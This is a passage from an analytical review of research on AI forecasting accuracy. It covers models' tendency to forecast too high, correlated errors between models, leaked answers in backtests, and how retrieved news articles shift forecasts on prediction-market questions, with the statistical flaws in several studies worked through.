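| Average signed error | +0.118 | +0.071 | +0.140 | not given |
| Brier score, all 568 questions | 0.183 | 0.161 | 0.182 | 0.084 |
| Brier score, 414 questions without suspected leaks | 0.242 | 0.212 | 0.248 | 0.100 |

These models had no retrieved news, so it can't have caused their positive errors, although adding articles can raise forecasts further. Forecasts were also too high by a similar amount in an older test, *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* (2024). Its 12 models, including PaLM 2 and Falcon-180B, gave forecasts averaging 57% on 31 questions, of which 14 (45%) resolved yes. With so few questions, the share of yes outcomes has a standard error of about nine points, so the 12-point gap is weak evidence by itself.

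If fewer than half of the events happened, the models' forecasts may be too high because of hedging toward 50% rather than a yes-bias. Spiro found that events to which the models gave a probability of about 50% usually happened less often than that, which fits both explanations. Asking each question in reverse too ("Will the ceasefire fail to hold?") would distinguish them. A model with a yes-bias would give forecasts that are too high for both versions, while a hedging model's forecasts would be too high for the less likely version and too low for the other.

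The crowd's Brier score was about half that of the best model, but the comparison favoured the crowd because Metaculus forecasters could follow the news and revise their answers, while the models had only a fixed description. The gap is also out of date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between superforecasters and systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts general-purpose models only about six months behind such specialised systems. Newer models may still have the same lean despite their better accuracy.

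### Why errors correlate without a shared bias

Spiro correlated the models' signed errors across the questions. The correlation was 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini, for an average of 0.77. Spiro compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 for members of a human crowd and concludes that the three models are in effect "a single oracle with noise". By the formula given earlier for correlated states, three forecasters with this correlation are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

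Shared errors are hard to interpret because each model's error on a question is its forecast minus the same outcome. When something surprising happens, every forecaster that gave it a low probability is wrong at once, whether or not they reached their forecasts in the same way.

Suppose two models choose their forecasts at random, independently of each other and of what happens, and each model's forecasts have a variance of 0.04. If 40% of the events happen, the outcomes have a variance of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Each model's errors then have a variance of 0.24 + 0.04 = 0.28. The outcome is the only thing the two errors have in common, so their covariance is 0.24, and the correlation is

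0.24 / (0.24 + 0.04) ≈ 0.86.

Two models that know nothing and share no bias would therefore have a higher correlation than the real ones did.

Real models' forecasts are somewhat informative, which lowers the figure. Subtracting the square of each model's average error from its Brier score gives an error variance of about 0.16 for all three. Suppose two models have that error variance, are well calibrated apart from a constant bias, and make forecasts that are related only because both tend towards the right answer. The correlation between their errors is then the error variance divided by the outcome variance, which is 0.16 / 0.24 = 0.67 if 40% of the events happened and 0.16 / 0.21 = 0.76 if 30% did. Spiro doesn't report what share happened. The models surely also drew on the same facts, which would make their errors correlate more strongly still.

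The correlation of 0.77 is therefore not evidence of shared bias. It also can't show the bias the models most clearly share, which is forecasting too high on average, because adding ten points to every forecast leaves a correlation unchanged. The better evidence for that bias is that all three average errors are positive.

The human figure of 0.1 to 0.3 is a poor comparison too. Spiro takes it from Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2014) rather than from the people who answered these questions. The errors of two Metaculus forecasters would also contain the same outcomes, and this study doesn't show how strongly those errors would correlate.

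### Leaked outcomes

Spiro's questions were about past events, so some of the answers may have been in the models' training data. Spiro flagged a question as a likely leak if all three models gave the correct answer a probability above 95%. Removing the 154 flagged questions (27%) left the average correlation almost unchanged at 0.78.

Some of the questions this filter flagged were probably just easy, and it misses leaks that reached only one or two of the models or that a model remembered only well enough to forecast 90%. It also removes questions *because* the models got them right, which makes the remaining set look harder. This partly explains why the models' Brier scores are so much worse in the last row of the table. Neither row is a clean measure of their skill.

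Spiro argues that leaks make the measured bias too small, since a model that knows the answer has an error close to zero. This is reasonable for the average over all questions, but less reassuring for comparisons between subjects or periods, because the models may have seen more answers about some than others. Backtests like this have also misled people about accuracy. According to *ai forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say*, most claims that bots match the best humans came from questions that had already resolved, and live tests with large samples had not reliably reproduced them.

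### Errors by subject, before and after ChatGPT

The claim about inheritance comes from a smaller set of about 250 questions in five subjects. Spiro calculated the average signed error in each subject for the three models together and for the Metaculus crowd. Spiro also split the crowd's errors by whether the question resolved before or after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

| Subject | Models | Questions before | Crowd before | Questions after | Crowd after |
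|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | +0.249 | 16 | +0.250 | 8 | −0.081 |
| Society | +0.167 | 31 | +0.133 | 15 | +0.027 |
| Health | +0.121 | 34 | −0.016 | 6 | +0.168 |
| Economics | +0.079 | 20 | +0.001 | 11 | +0.017 |
| Geopolitics | +0.074 | 90 | +0.068 | 19 | −0.065 |

The models' errors correlate at 0.87 with the errors Metaculus users made before ChatGPT's release and at −0.28 with those they made afterward. Because people could not have copied ChatGPT before it existed, Spiro takes the first figure as a sign that the models learned existing human biases from the media and other writing that also shaped the users' views. The later drop might mean that users had noticed the models' mistakes and were correcting for them.

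Five data points are too few to support either reading. The first correlation has a *p*-value of 0.053 and an approximate 95% interval of −0.04 to 0.99, and the second has a *p*-value of 0.65 and an interval of −0.93 to 0.80. Spiro's own test of the change between the two periods gave a *p*-value of 0.92, and the paper calls the result suggestive rather than conclusive.

The reversal depends on eight technology questions. Without the technology row, the correlations are 0.55 before ChatGPT and 0.41 after it. The crowd's Brier score implies a typical error of about 0.29 on a single question, so an average over six or eight questions has a standard error of 0.10 to 0.12. Four of the five numbers in the last column are smaller than that.

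Shared outcomes can also distort this comparison. If unusually few of the 16 early technology events happened, both the crowd and the models would look too optimistic about technology, even if neither had any special belief about it. The paper gives only one column for the models, covering both periods, and about three-quarters of all the questions resolved before ChatGPT was released. The models' column therefore shares many more outcomes with the earlier crowd than with the later one, which alone would make its correlation with the earlier crowd higher.

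Spiro also tested whether people had begun to copy the models, by comparing the crowd's forecasts before November 2022 with its forecasts after January 2023 on 179 questions that were open before and after the release. The crowd moved slightly towards the models, but both were also moving towards the truth. After controlling for the outcome, the crowd moved about 0.2 points for every ten-point gap between its forecast and theirs, with a 95% interval from −0.3 to +0.7 points. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size, so the result is inconclusive.

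### A million crowd forecasts

*The knowability of the future* (Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues, 2026), a preprint whose final version appeared in the journal PNAS, provides a much larger human benchmark. It compared about a million crowd forecasts with what happened. The forecasts covered 12 subjects and came from Metaculus and the prediction markets Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold. Overall, the crowds were very well calibrated. Their calibration was already good a quarter of the way through a contract's life, according to *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), an article on the Russian-language news site NEWSru.co.il. Forecasts later became more accurate mainly because people got better at telling which events would happen.

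According to NEWSru.co.il, however, the crowds systematically overestimated the chances of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated the chances of events involving elections. These errors can partly cancel out in an overall figure, much as the Hedger's did.

Economists disagree about how impressive the overall result is. Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, writes that one "can't beat that". Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, calls calibration "kind of a dumb standard", because a market that gave every sports team a 50% chance would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone predict the winner. Decker prefers the Brier score, which rewards forecasts that separate winners from losers. Errors broken down by subject are more useful than either overall measure for studying inherited bias.

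They give Spiro's claim some support. The models overestimated the likelihood of events in technology and geopolitics, as did the crowds and, before ChatGPT, the Metaculus forecasters. But the models overestimated it in all five subjects, so a general bias toward yes would have produced the same agreement. They also overestimated it least in geopolitics.

Elections would be a much better test, though Spiro has no separate category for them. A model with a yes-bias should overestimate the probability of election events, as it does for everything else. If models without news instead underestimated election events and overestimated wars, as people do, that would be hard to explain except by a shared source. The crowds' underestimates for elections are also hard to explain with a simple theory of attention bias, which would predict overestimates because elections get enormous coverage.

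Crowd forecasts are useful for measuring human error, but they can't stand in for the truth, because forecasters on these platforms read the news too and may have picked up its distortions. In Khandoga and colleagues' study of the Ukraine war, Polymarket overestimated Russian captures, so a model that agreed perfectly with the market would have made the same mistake.

There is also evidence that AI forecasters don't just repeat the crowd's errors. Alur and colleagues found that their system was less accurate than the consensus on actively traded prediction markets, but that combining the two was more accurate than the consensus alone, which can happen only if their errors differ. Unlike Spiro's models, their system searches the news, so the difference might come from the search rather than from training.

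### A fairer comparison

A fair test would use questions that open after the models' training ends, so the answers can't leak into the training data. It would record the models' and the crowd's forecasts on the same day, so the crowd doesn't benefit from later news. It would also give both the same background information, since otherwise a difference in information could look like a difference in bias.

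To compare errors by subject, a researcher could randomly split each subject's questions in half, then calculate the crowd's average error on one half and the models' on the other. A run of surprising outcomes in one half would then affect only one average. The models' errors have a standard deviation of about 0.4, so measuring their average in one subject with a standard error of 0.03 takes (0.4 / 0.03)², or about 180 questions per half. Spiro had 24 questions on technology in total. More subjects would help too. With five, a correlation must exceed 0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, but with the 12 in the PNAS study, 0.58 would be enough.

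To fix the correlation between models, the researcher should instead calculate it separately for events that happened and events that didn't. Within each group, every error is a forecast minus the same number, so the outcome can't create a correlation. The correlation between the two random models would drop from 0.86 to zero. Any correlation left between real models could come from shared knowledge as well as shared bias, so the researcher should also calculate it for pairs of Metaculus forecasters on the same questions.

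Even if models' errors closely matched people's, that wouldn't show that the news caused them. To show that, a researcher would also have to measure how much the news over-reports each subject and check whether the models' errors follow the coverage even where people's errors don't.

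## Adding news to 150 prediction-market questions

Spiro's models made their forecasts without news, so that study can't show what articles add. Karkar and Chopra asked four models the same 150 questions with and without recent news. Accuracy hardly changed overall, but it fell on questions about entertainment and technology and rose on those about finance and sports. Karkar and Chopra attribute the lost accuracy to three mistakes by the models: giving too much weight to recent headlines, treating rumours as facts, and misreading what a question is about. The models' written answers support the misreading explanation well but the other two poorly.

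### Two versions of each question

Karkar and Chopra started with about 10,000 questions from Polymarket, Metaculus and Manifold, covering January to July 2025. They dropped those with little trading and had Gemini 2.5 Flash remove private or trivial ones, such as whether a particular user would be active on Manifold again before April. From the 392 that remained, they drew 25 each on politics, entertainment, sports, technology, finance and geopolitics.

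GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered each question twice. The first prompt contained only the question and its creation date. The second added up to ten news snippets, which the researchers found by entering the question's text into the search engine Exa. They removed anything published after the creation date, so the models had roughly the news available to a person when the market opened. Both prompts instructed the model to list reasons for no and for yes, give a first probability, reconsider it, and then write YES or NO with a confidence between 0 and 1.

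### Accuracy by category

The table averages the four models' accuracy.

| Category | Without news | With news | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% | −14 |
| Technology | 68% | 58% | −10 |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% | −5 |
| Politics | 67% | 68% | +1 |
| Sports | 52% | 59% | +7 |
| Finance | 47% | 59% | +12 |

Each percentage covers four models' answers to 25 questions, so it is also the number of correct answers out of 100. Overall, the models gave 382 correct answers out of 600 without news and 373 with it.

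The differences between categories are not very reliable, because one question changes a model's accuracy in a category by four points. In half of the 24 comparisons (four models in six categories), the number of correct answers changed by at most one. GPT-4.1 got seven more finance questions right, which was more than half of the total gain in that category.

Chance alone could produce most of these changes. Suppose the news reverses a model's answer on nine of 25 questions, and each reversal is equally likely to help or hurt. The net change then has a standard deviation of √9 = 3 questions, or 12 points. Only two of the 24 changes are more than twice that size: DeepSeek-R1 fell 28 points in entertainment, and GPT-4.1 rose 28 points in finance. Averaging the models' results removes less of this noise than it seems to, because all four models answered the same questions with the same snippets.

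Karkar and Chopra also don't report how many questions resolved yes. If 21 of the 25 geopolitics questions resolved no, a model that always answered no would score 84%, the same as three of the four models scored without news. They don't report signed errors either, so we can't tell whether news made the models too alarmed or too ready to expect an event.

### What "confidence" meant

A model that thinks an event has a 15% chance could answer "NO, 0.85", meaning 85% confidence in no, or "NO, 0.15", meaning a 15% probability of yes. The prompt didn't specify which to use. Karkar and Chopra's formula for the Brier score requires the probability of yes. If the event doesn't happen, entering 0.85 instead of 0.15 raises the squared error from 0.02 to 0.72, so a confident, correct no would be scored as a very poor forecast.

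The published scores suggest that this happened. A model that gives yes more than 50% when it answers yes, and less than 50% when it answers no, has a squared error of at most 0.25 on each correct answer and at most 1 on each wrong one. With accuracy *a*, its Brier score therefore can't exceed

0.25*a* + (1 − *a*) = 1 − 0.75*a*.

Karkar and Chopra report Brier scores for GPT-4.1 on the geopolitics questions that are higher than its accuracy allows. Without news, it was right on 88% of the questions, so its Brier score could be at most 0.34, but they report 0.40. With news, it was right on 76%, so its score could be at most 0.43, but they report 0.46.

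Their records of individual answers also mix the two meanings. For one question that a model answered "no", they recorded 0.66, its confidence in no. For another, where the model wrote "NO" and 0.65, they recorded 0.35, the probability of yes.

The Brier scores and calibration errors are therefore unreliable, at least for GPT-4.1. Its Brier score on sports improved from 0.45 to 0.27 with news even though it got one more question wrong, perhaps because it had started using the number differently. This problem doesn't affect accuracy, which depends only on the YES or NO, but accuracy is a crude measure of a forecast. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) gives the example of an event with a true probability of 60%. A forecaster who answers 60% and one who answers 100% have the same expected accuracy, but their expected Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.40.

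The models' full answers make it possible to work out the probability of yes in the three examples Karkar and Chopra use to explain the mistakes. They don't say which model made each mistake, but it can't have been DeepSeek-R1, because it gave no written reasoning.

| Question | Outcome | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 above 6,050 on 13 June 2025? | No | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Tariffs on China above 150% by the end of June? | No | 0.12 | 0.42 |
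| Will MATS applications open in March? | Yes | 0.58 | 0.35 |

All three forecasts got worse. The biggest shift was on tariffs, but because it didn't cross 50%, it had no effect on accuracy.

### Recent headlines and the S&P 500

The question about the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares, dates from 11 June. According to the snippets, the index was near 6,000 and analysts had raised their targets for it. Karkar and Chopra call the move from 0.34 to 0.54 recency bias, meaning that the latest headlines outweighed the model's knowledge of how markets usually behave.

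But the model's first forecast was low mainly because it lacked the index's current level. It had given yes a 10% chance if the index was at 5,800 and 50% to 65% if it was already at 6,000 or higher. According to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher* (2025), the index rose 23 points on 12 June to close at 6,045.26, so it had closed at about 6,022 the day before. The news showed which case applied, and 0.54 is within the range the model had given for that case.

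The forecast was probably still somewhat too high. Over two days, an index is about as likely to fall as to rise, so the chance that it will end above a level it hasn't reached should be below 50%. The model's answer treated a 0.8% rise over two days as common, with a 45% to 55% chance. If two-day changes have a standard deviation of 1.5%, a rise that large happens about 30% of the time. The answer also slightly favored yes because of the analysts' upgrades, even though their targets were for the end of the year. So the headlines had some influence, but the larger error was overestimating how often the index rises that much in two days.

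The outcome is weak evidence of whether the forecast was reasonable. On 12 June the index was less than five points short of the threshold. The next day it fell 1.1% after Israel attacked Iran (Choe, McHugh and Jiang, 2025, *Oil prices jump and Dow plummets 1.8% after Israel’s attack on Iran*). To demonstrate recency bias, researchers would need to check across many such questions whether the forecasts were too high after a run of good headlines and too low after a run of bad ones.

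### Rumours and the China tariffs

Karkar and Chopra write that on the tariff question, a model switched from a confident no to yes after reading headlines from late April and May that tariffs were "likely" to rise to 150%. That would be a clear case of treating speculation as a decision, and a careless one, since the question was about tariffs *above* 150%.

The published full answer doesn't match this account. The model answered no both times. The question also dates from 11 April, so headlines from late April and May should have been removed. The account may describe another model's answer, but then the evidence for it is missing.

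In the published answer, the model learned an important fact from the news. Without news, it had no information about that spring's trade war and treated a tariff above 150% as an extreme step. The snippets reported recent increases to 125% and as much as 145%. These reports were largely accurate. *US and China announce a deal to cut tariffs* (Marx and Feng, 2025) puts the rate at 145% or more before a deal in May cut it to a base of 30%. A model that learns that tariffs are five points below the threshold, and have just risen several times, should raise its forecast. It is hard to judge from one case whether the forecast of 0.42 was too high. The model's reasoning did allow for a pause after such large increases, and it included the point that a rise to exactly 150% wouldn't count.

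### MATS and the trucking show

The third example is much more convincing. The question was about a training programme called MATS, which had usually opened applications around March. Without news, the model identified the programme and forecast a 58% chance of yes. But the search returned articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, a late-March event with the same initials. The model reasoned that exhibitors would have to apply months before the show and lowered its forecast to 30%. It then considered that the question might be about a different MATS, but raised the forecast only to 35%.

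Karkar and Chopra call this definition drift. The articles were accurate but about the wrong subject, and the trucking show probably came up because it gets more coverage. This is a form of attention bias, though it affects the model's choice of subject rather than its estimate of how likely an event is.

A second search for the programme's full name might have prevented the mistake, but the researchers ran only one search per question. Alur and colleagues compared several ways of searching on ForecastBench questions. With no search, their system's Brier score was 0.123. Running three prewritten queries through the weaker of two search providers barely improved it, to 0.122. When the system could choose each query based on earlier results and used the better provider, the score fell to 0.114. Alur and colleagues suspect that the weaker provider's pages contained less relevant information.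 A poor result from adding news may therefore be due to the search.

However, more searching doesn't always improve forecasts. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) compares two methods on 37 Polymarket events using GPT-5.4. In one, the model worked out what information it needed before searching. In the other, it searched freely and then built its estimate from what it found. The free search used about twice as many queries (23.9 against 11.7) and collected more redundant or irrelevant material. Its Brier score was slightly worse (0.088 against 0.080), but with 37 events that difference could easily be chance.

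### Updating a forecast as news arrives

Karkar and Chopra gave each model a single batch of news. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) studied how forecasts change as stories come in. They took yes-or-no questions from Metaculus with at least 100 forecasts each. When a user commented on a question, they searched for articles from the week before and kept the one that best matched the comment. This gave them 1,613 question-article pairs.

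Yuan and colleagues tested three small versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and three comparable models without its training in reasoning. Each model made one forecast as of the question's opening date and another as of the news item's date, with the news headline in the prompt. They recorded whether the forecast rose, fell or stayed the same, and compared this with the change in the Metaculus crowd's forecast over the same period. The table shows how often the three DeepSeek-R1 models agreed with the crowd.

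| DeepSeek-R1 version | Latest news item only | All news items so far |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 25% | 26% |
| Qwen-7B | 35% | 32% |
| Llama-8B | 34% | 30% |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that models often get the direction right but change their forecasts too little. The claim about direction seems generous, because choosing among the three labels at random would give 33% agreement. The models often changed their forecasts when the crowd did not. When given the full sequence of news, the two larger models did this even more often and agreed with the crowd less.

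Some of this movement may have nothing to do with the news. The models answered on a scale from 1 to 10, so the smallest change they could make was ten percentage points, while the crowd could move by one. Their answers were also randomly sampled, so a model might give 6 one time and 7 the next with no new information. Asking the same question twice without news would have shown how much of the movement was noise, but Yuan and colleagues don't report such a test.

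They also asked the models directly whether a news item should move the forecast up, down or not at all. Agreement rose to 47% for Qwen-7B and 49% for Llama-8B, and both models now tended to choose "still", the opposite of their earlier mistake. But a longer run of news lowered Llama-8B's agreement to 44% and raised the number of wrong "up" answers Qwen-7B gave from 221 to 278 in cases where the crowd hadn't moved. This fits Lu and Zhang's finding that forecasts tend to rise with the number of articles.

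The crowd is an imperfect standard here. Its forecast reflected everything that had happened since the question opened, so a model shown only the latest headline would be expected to move less. Another test gives stronger evidence that these models use information poorly. Yuan and colleagues put the crowd's current forecast in the prompt, and the models' agreement with the crowd didn't measurably improve.

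### Newer models

Models with 8 billion parameters or fewer are a poor guide to the forecasters of late 2026. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5, on 230 Polymarket events from March to May 2026. Each model forecast each event on several dates, with and without tools to search and read an archive of 18.8 million news articles and run calculations.

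The tools made all 12 models more accurate. GPT-5.5 picked the right outcome 58% of the time with the tools and 44% without them. Its Brier score fell from 0.698 to 0.564. These scores are high because most of the questions had several possible answers, and the score adds up the squared errors for every answer. A forecast that gave every answer the same probability would have scored 0.771.

These models also made good use of new information. With tools, their average score improved from 0.670 in the first third of an event's life to 0.606 in the last third, while their score without tools stayed about the same. Scores improved by an average of 0.071 from one date to the next when there was a lot of new evidence, and by 0.007 when there was little. If the models had mostly been reacting to noise, more news would not have helped this much. But the market improved faster, from 0.597 to 0.438,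 so the models may still have been responding too little.

Ye and colleagues kept only events for which their archive had enough relevant evidence. This selection favoured news and would probably have excluded the MATS question. Their results show that news helps when good coverage exists, but not what happens when a search finds little or the wrong thing. The paper also doesn't report whether the remaining errors were skewed in a particular direction.

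It is also unclear whether news is less useful for some subjects. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* found that news improved forecasts on average and helped more in politics than in entertainment or sports. That partly agrees with Karkar and Chopra, who found that news made forecasts worse in entertainment, better in sports and barely different in politics. But *LLM-as-a-Prophet* used a random sample of 100 events from a collection that was 76% sports, so the sample probably included only about eight events on entertainment and seven on politics.

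### Separating the news from the reader

Karkar and Chopra gave different models the same articles, which helps show whether errors come from the news or the model. With snippets about entertainment, DeepSeek-R1 got seven more questions wrong, GPT-4.1 five and Claude 3.7 Sonnet three, while GPT-5 got one more right. GPT-5 didn't lose accuracy in any category, and its total rose from 94 correct answers to 99. This suggests that a model that interprets news better can avoid some of the harm. But GPT-5 had the lowest accuracy on entertainment without news, at 52%, so its accuracy had less room to fall. With news, it scored 56%, the same as Claude.

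The mistakes in the three examples came mostly from the model or the search. The S&P 500 forecast relied on a bad estimate of how often the index rises by 0.8%. Treating a rumoured tariff as settled would also be the model's error, because "likely" in a headline doesn't mean that something has happened. In the MATS example, the search returned the wrong articles and the model gave them too much weight.

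The news can still determine whether such mistakes are mostly too high or too low. News outlets report a tariff when an official proposes it, but often don't report that nothing came of it. A model that takes each proposal at face value would therefore overestimate how often governments act, even if every article was accurate. To check for this, Karkar and Chopra would have needed to separate snippets about decisions from snippets about possibilities, then see whether forecasts were too high mainly after those about possibilities.

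## How the amount of news raises a forecast

Lu and Zhang found that the small models they tested gave forecasts that were too high without news and even higher with it. Adding balanced articles also raised the forecasts slightly. Larger models mostly benefit from news, and there is little evidence that more articles alone raise their forecasts. Karkar and Chopra didn't report whether news made forecasts too high or too low.

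### Five hundred questions and three forecasters

Lu and Zhang sampled 500 yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench on subjects where news could plausibly help. Two-thirds of the questions came originally from Polymarket. Only 15% of the events in the full sample happened. All forecast dates fell after the models' training ended.

The forecasters used a smaller version of the design by Halawi and colleagues. For each question, a model wrote five search queries, and the system fetched the 20 closest matches among the articles the crawler had collected in the previous 60 days. The model rated the articles for relevance, summarised the most relevant ones and made five forecasts, and the system took the median.

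The models were Qwen2.5-7B and Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen ran in two versions. The plain version could use up to ten articles. The cautious version could use up to five, applied a stricter relevance filter, and was prompted to give base rates a lot of weight.

### Better ranking, higher forecasts

The signed errors below are the average forecast minus the base rate of 0.15.

| | Average forecast | Average signed error | AUC | Brier score |
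|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Qwen, no news | 0.33 | +0.18 | 0.707 | 0.159 |
| Plain Qwen, with news | 0.49 | +0.34 | 0.722 | 0.250 |
| Cautious Qwen, with news | 0.39 | +0.24 | 0.744 | 0.184 |
| Hermes, no news | 0.42 | +0.27 | 0.719 | 0.192 |
| Hermes, with news | 0.48 | +0.33 | 0.750 | 0.226 |
| Always answering 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.500 | 0.127 |

AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well a forecaster ranks events. It is the chance that the forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen event that didn't, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Because only the order matters, adding 0.1 to every forecast would leave the AUC unchanged, even if it made the Brier score much worse.

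News had a similar effect on the plain Qwen. Its AUC rose from 0.707 to 0.722, so it ranked events slightly better. But its average forecast rose from 0.33 to 0.49, and its Brier score worsened from 0.159 to 0.250, which is what a forecaster would get by answering 0.5 to everything. The Brier score equals the variance of the errors plus the square of the average signed error. The squared average error grew from about 0.03 to 0.12, which accounts for about nine-tenths of the increase in the Brier score.

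The improvement in ranking is less certain. Only 75 of the events happened, so each AUC has a standard error of about 0.035. The plain Qwen's AUC rose by 0.015, which could easily be due to chance, and Hermes's rose by 0.031.

Both models' forecasts were already too high without news, like those in Spiro's study. Hedging can't be the main reason, because it would also make forecasts for likely events too low. The expected calibration error and the average signed error are almost equal (0.343 and 0.34 for the plain Qwen with news). Gaps in opposite directions cancel in the signed error but not in the calibration error, so the forecasts must have been too high in nearly every probability bin. For example, the plain Qwen gave the football club Nice a 25% chance of winning the 2025–26 French league, while the market gave it 1%.

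None of the five set-ups had a better Brier score than always answering 0.15, even though that answer doesn't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. However, a forecaster wouldn't know the exact base rate in advance. Market prices scored 0.074.

### Do more articles cause higher forecasts?

Forecasts averaged 0.20 when the system found no relevant articles and 0.46 when it found three to five. Lu and Zhang don't say which forecaster these averages describe, but the limit of five articles suggests it was the cautious Qwen.

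This difference of 0.26 doesn't prove that the articles raised the forecasts, because likely events may attract more coverage. A bill about to come to a vote gets more articles than one stuck in committee, and it deserves a higher probability. The paper doesn't report how many of the events in each group happened, so we can't tell how much of the difference was justified. It can't all have been justified if the forecasts were well above 15% overall.

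Comparing the same questions with and without news avoids this problem. With news, the plain Qwen's average forecast rose by 0.16 and Hermes's by 0.06, and both moved further from the truth. This is good evidence that the news raised the forecasts, but the cause could be what the articles said rather than how many there were.

To separate the two, Lu and Zhang had a model write five news articles about each question, giving equal weight to developments that pointed towards yes and towards no. They added these to the articles the system could find.

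| | Rise in average forecast | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Qwen | +0.036 | 0.250 | 0.272 |
| Cautious Qwen | +0.070 | 0.184 | 0.227 |
| Hermes | +0.029 | 0.226 | 0.252 |

The plain Qwen's forecast for a question changed by an average of 0.06, up or down, between two runs with the same articles. An effect of 0.03 would therefore be hard to notice on any one question. Over 500 questions, though, these random changes mostly cancel out and would shift the average by well under 0.01. The average also rose for all three forecasters, so the effect is probably real, but it is small compared with the difference of 0.26 between questions with no articles and those with three to five.

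The cautious Qwen's forecasts rose most, even though it was prompted to be sceptical of speculative reports. This may be because its strict filter let through few ordinary articles, so balanced articles made up more of what it read.

The balanced articles may also have leaned towards yes. The paper gives an example article for a question about whether Tether, a company that issues a digital currency, would become insolvent in 2025. The article describes subpoenas from two regulators and a reserve shortfall of nearly $1 billion, so a reader who believed it should think insolvency more likely. If many of the articles were like this one, part of the rise was a reasonable response to their content. Asking the opposite question ("Will Tether remain solvent?") with the same articles would help test this, because an article that makes insolvency more likely should lower that forecast. If both forecasts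 rose, the articles' content couldn't fully explain the rise.

### Why coverage invites this error

As with the tariff proposals, outlets report that something might happen but often don't report that it didn't. A search about a company's possible sale will therefore find mostly articles that treat the sale as a real possibility, whether or not it happens.

Such articles are evidence, but often weak evidence. Suppose that 15% of the sales that companies discuss go through, and that the press reports on 90% of the talks that succeed and 70% of those that fail. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a sale after a report is

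0.15 × 0.9 / (0.15 × 0.9 + 0.85 × 0.7) ≈ 0.18.

The first news report should raise the forecast by only about three percentage points, to 0.18, and the forecast should stay there if four more outlets repeat the same story. A forecaster that treated all five articles as independent would multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio, 0.9 / 0.7, five times and end up at 0.38.

A lack of coverage is also evidence. In this example, the chance of a sale falls to 0.06 if there has been no report, so a forecaster should give a lower probability when a search finds nothing. The mistake is to raise the forecast too much when there is coverage.

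Lu and Zhang didn't test whether their models count a repeated story more than once, but they suggest that the models treat any article on the topic as strong evidence. With ordinary news, some forecasts were badly wrong because genuine reports suggested the wrong outcome. One example involved a reported letter of apology from Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, to Donald Trump.

### The publisher's name made no difference

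Lu and Zhang put different publishers' names on the same set of fabricated articles, all of which supported a yes, and the names made almost no difference to the forecasts. Forecasts rose by 0.215 with the names of major news agencies, 0.212 with obscure websites and 0.214 with the most common outlets in the archive. A careful reader would give more weight to a Reuters report than to the same claim on an unknown website. *One Fabrication Is Enough* found that fabricated articles also move the forecasts of newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5.

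The models may have ignored the publishers' names, or they may never have received them. The published prompts have fields for the question and the article but no separate field for the publisher. Either way, a rumour on five minor websites could affect these forecasters as much as five newspaper reports.

### Do larger models show the same inflation?

Lu and Zhang call the rise in forecasts a known failure, citing Halawi and colleagues, though they accept that larger models may be more sceptical. But the main results in the cited paper suggest the opposite. Its GPT-4 system became more accurate as the number of relevant articles grew, and most of the system's calibration error came from underconfidence. However, questions with a lot of coverage may be easier, so these results don't rule out that more articles inflate forecasts somewhat.

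News improves the accuracy of many newer systems. On ForecastBench questions, search lowered the Brier score of the system built by Alur and colleagues from 0.116 to 0.085. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 287 questions. Retrieval improved every model's Brier score and lowered the calibration error of all but Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the least accurate of the eight, which uses only 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time.

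These results don't rule out inflation either, because 62% of the events happened, so raising every forecast could have improved the scores. Wang and colleagues also used 300 Polymarket questions, of which only 22% resolved yes, so inflated forecasts would have reduced accuracy. The table shows their results converted to Brier scores.

| | Without news | With a news archive |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.150 | 0.146 |
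| GLM 5.3 | 0.157 | 0.144 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.167 | 0.149 |

All three models improved, including a newer and larger relative of the Qwen model that Lu and Zhang tested. If news had raised the newer model's average forecast by 0.16, as it did for the plain Qwen, its score would probably have got worse. Better ranking could still hide a rise of a few points in the average forecast.

In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) come closest to testing how the number of articles affects a newer model's forecasts. They collected search results for 150 prediction-market questions every two days, before anyone knew the outcomes. Gemini 3.8 Flash later made two forecasts for each date, one using only the latest results and one using everything collected up to then. Its average forecast was about 0.008 lower when it read everything. Across the four main models, the number of search results had almost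 no relationship with accuracy.

The test might have missed the kind of inflation seen in small models. The system merged near-duplicate articles before the model read them, so repeated stories were less likely to mislead it. Even the latest results alone included about 40 web pages per question before filtering, whereas the small models' forecasts rose between zero and five articles.

Tao and colleagues also found that the average of the four models' forecasts was about as well calibrated as the market, but only about half as good at distinguishing the events that would happen from those that wouldn't. For the small models, by contrast, news slightly improved their ranking of events but made their forecasts much too high.

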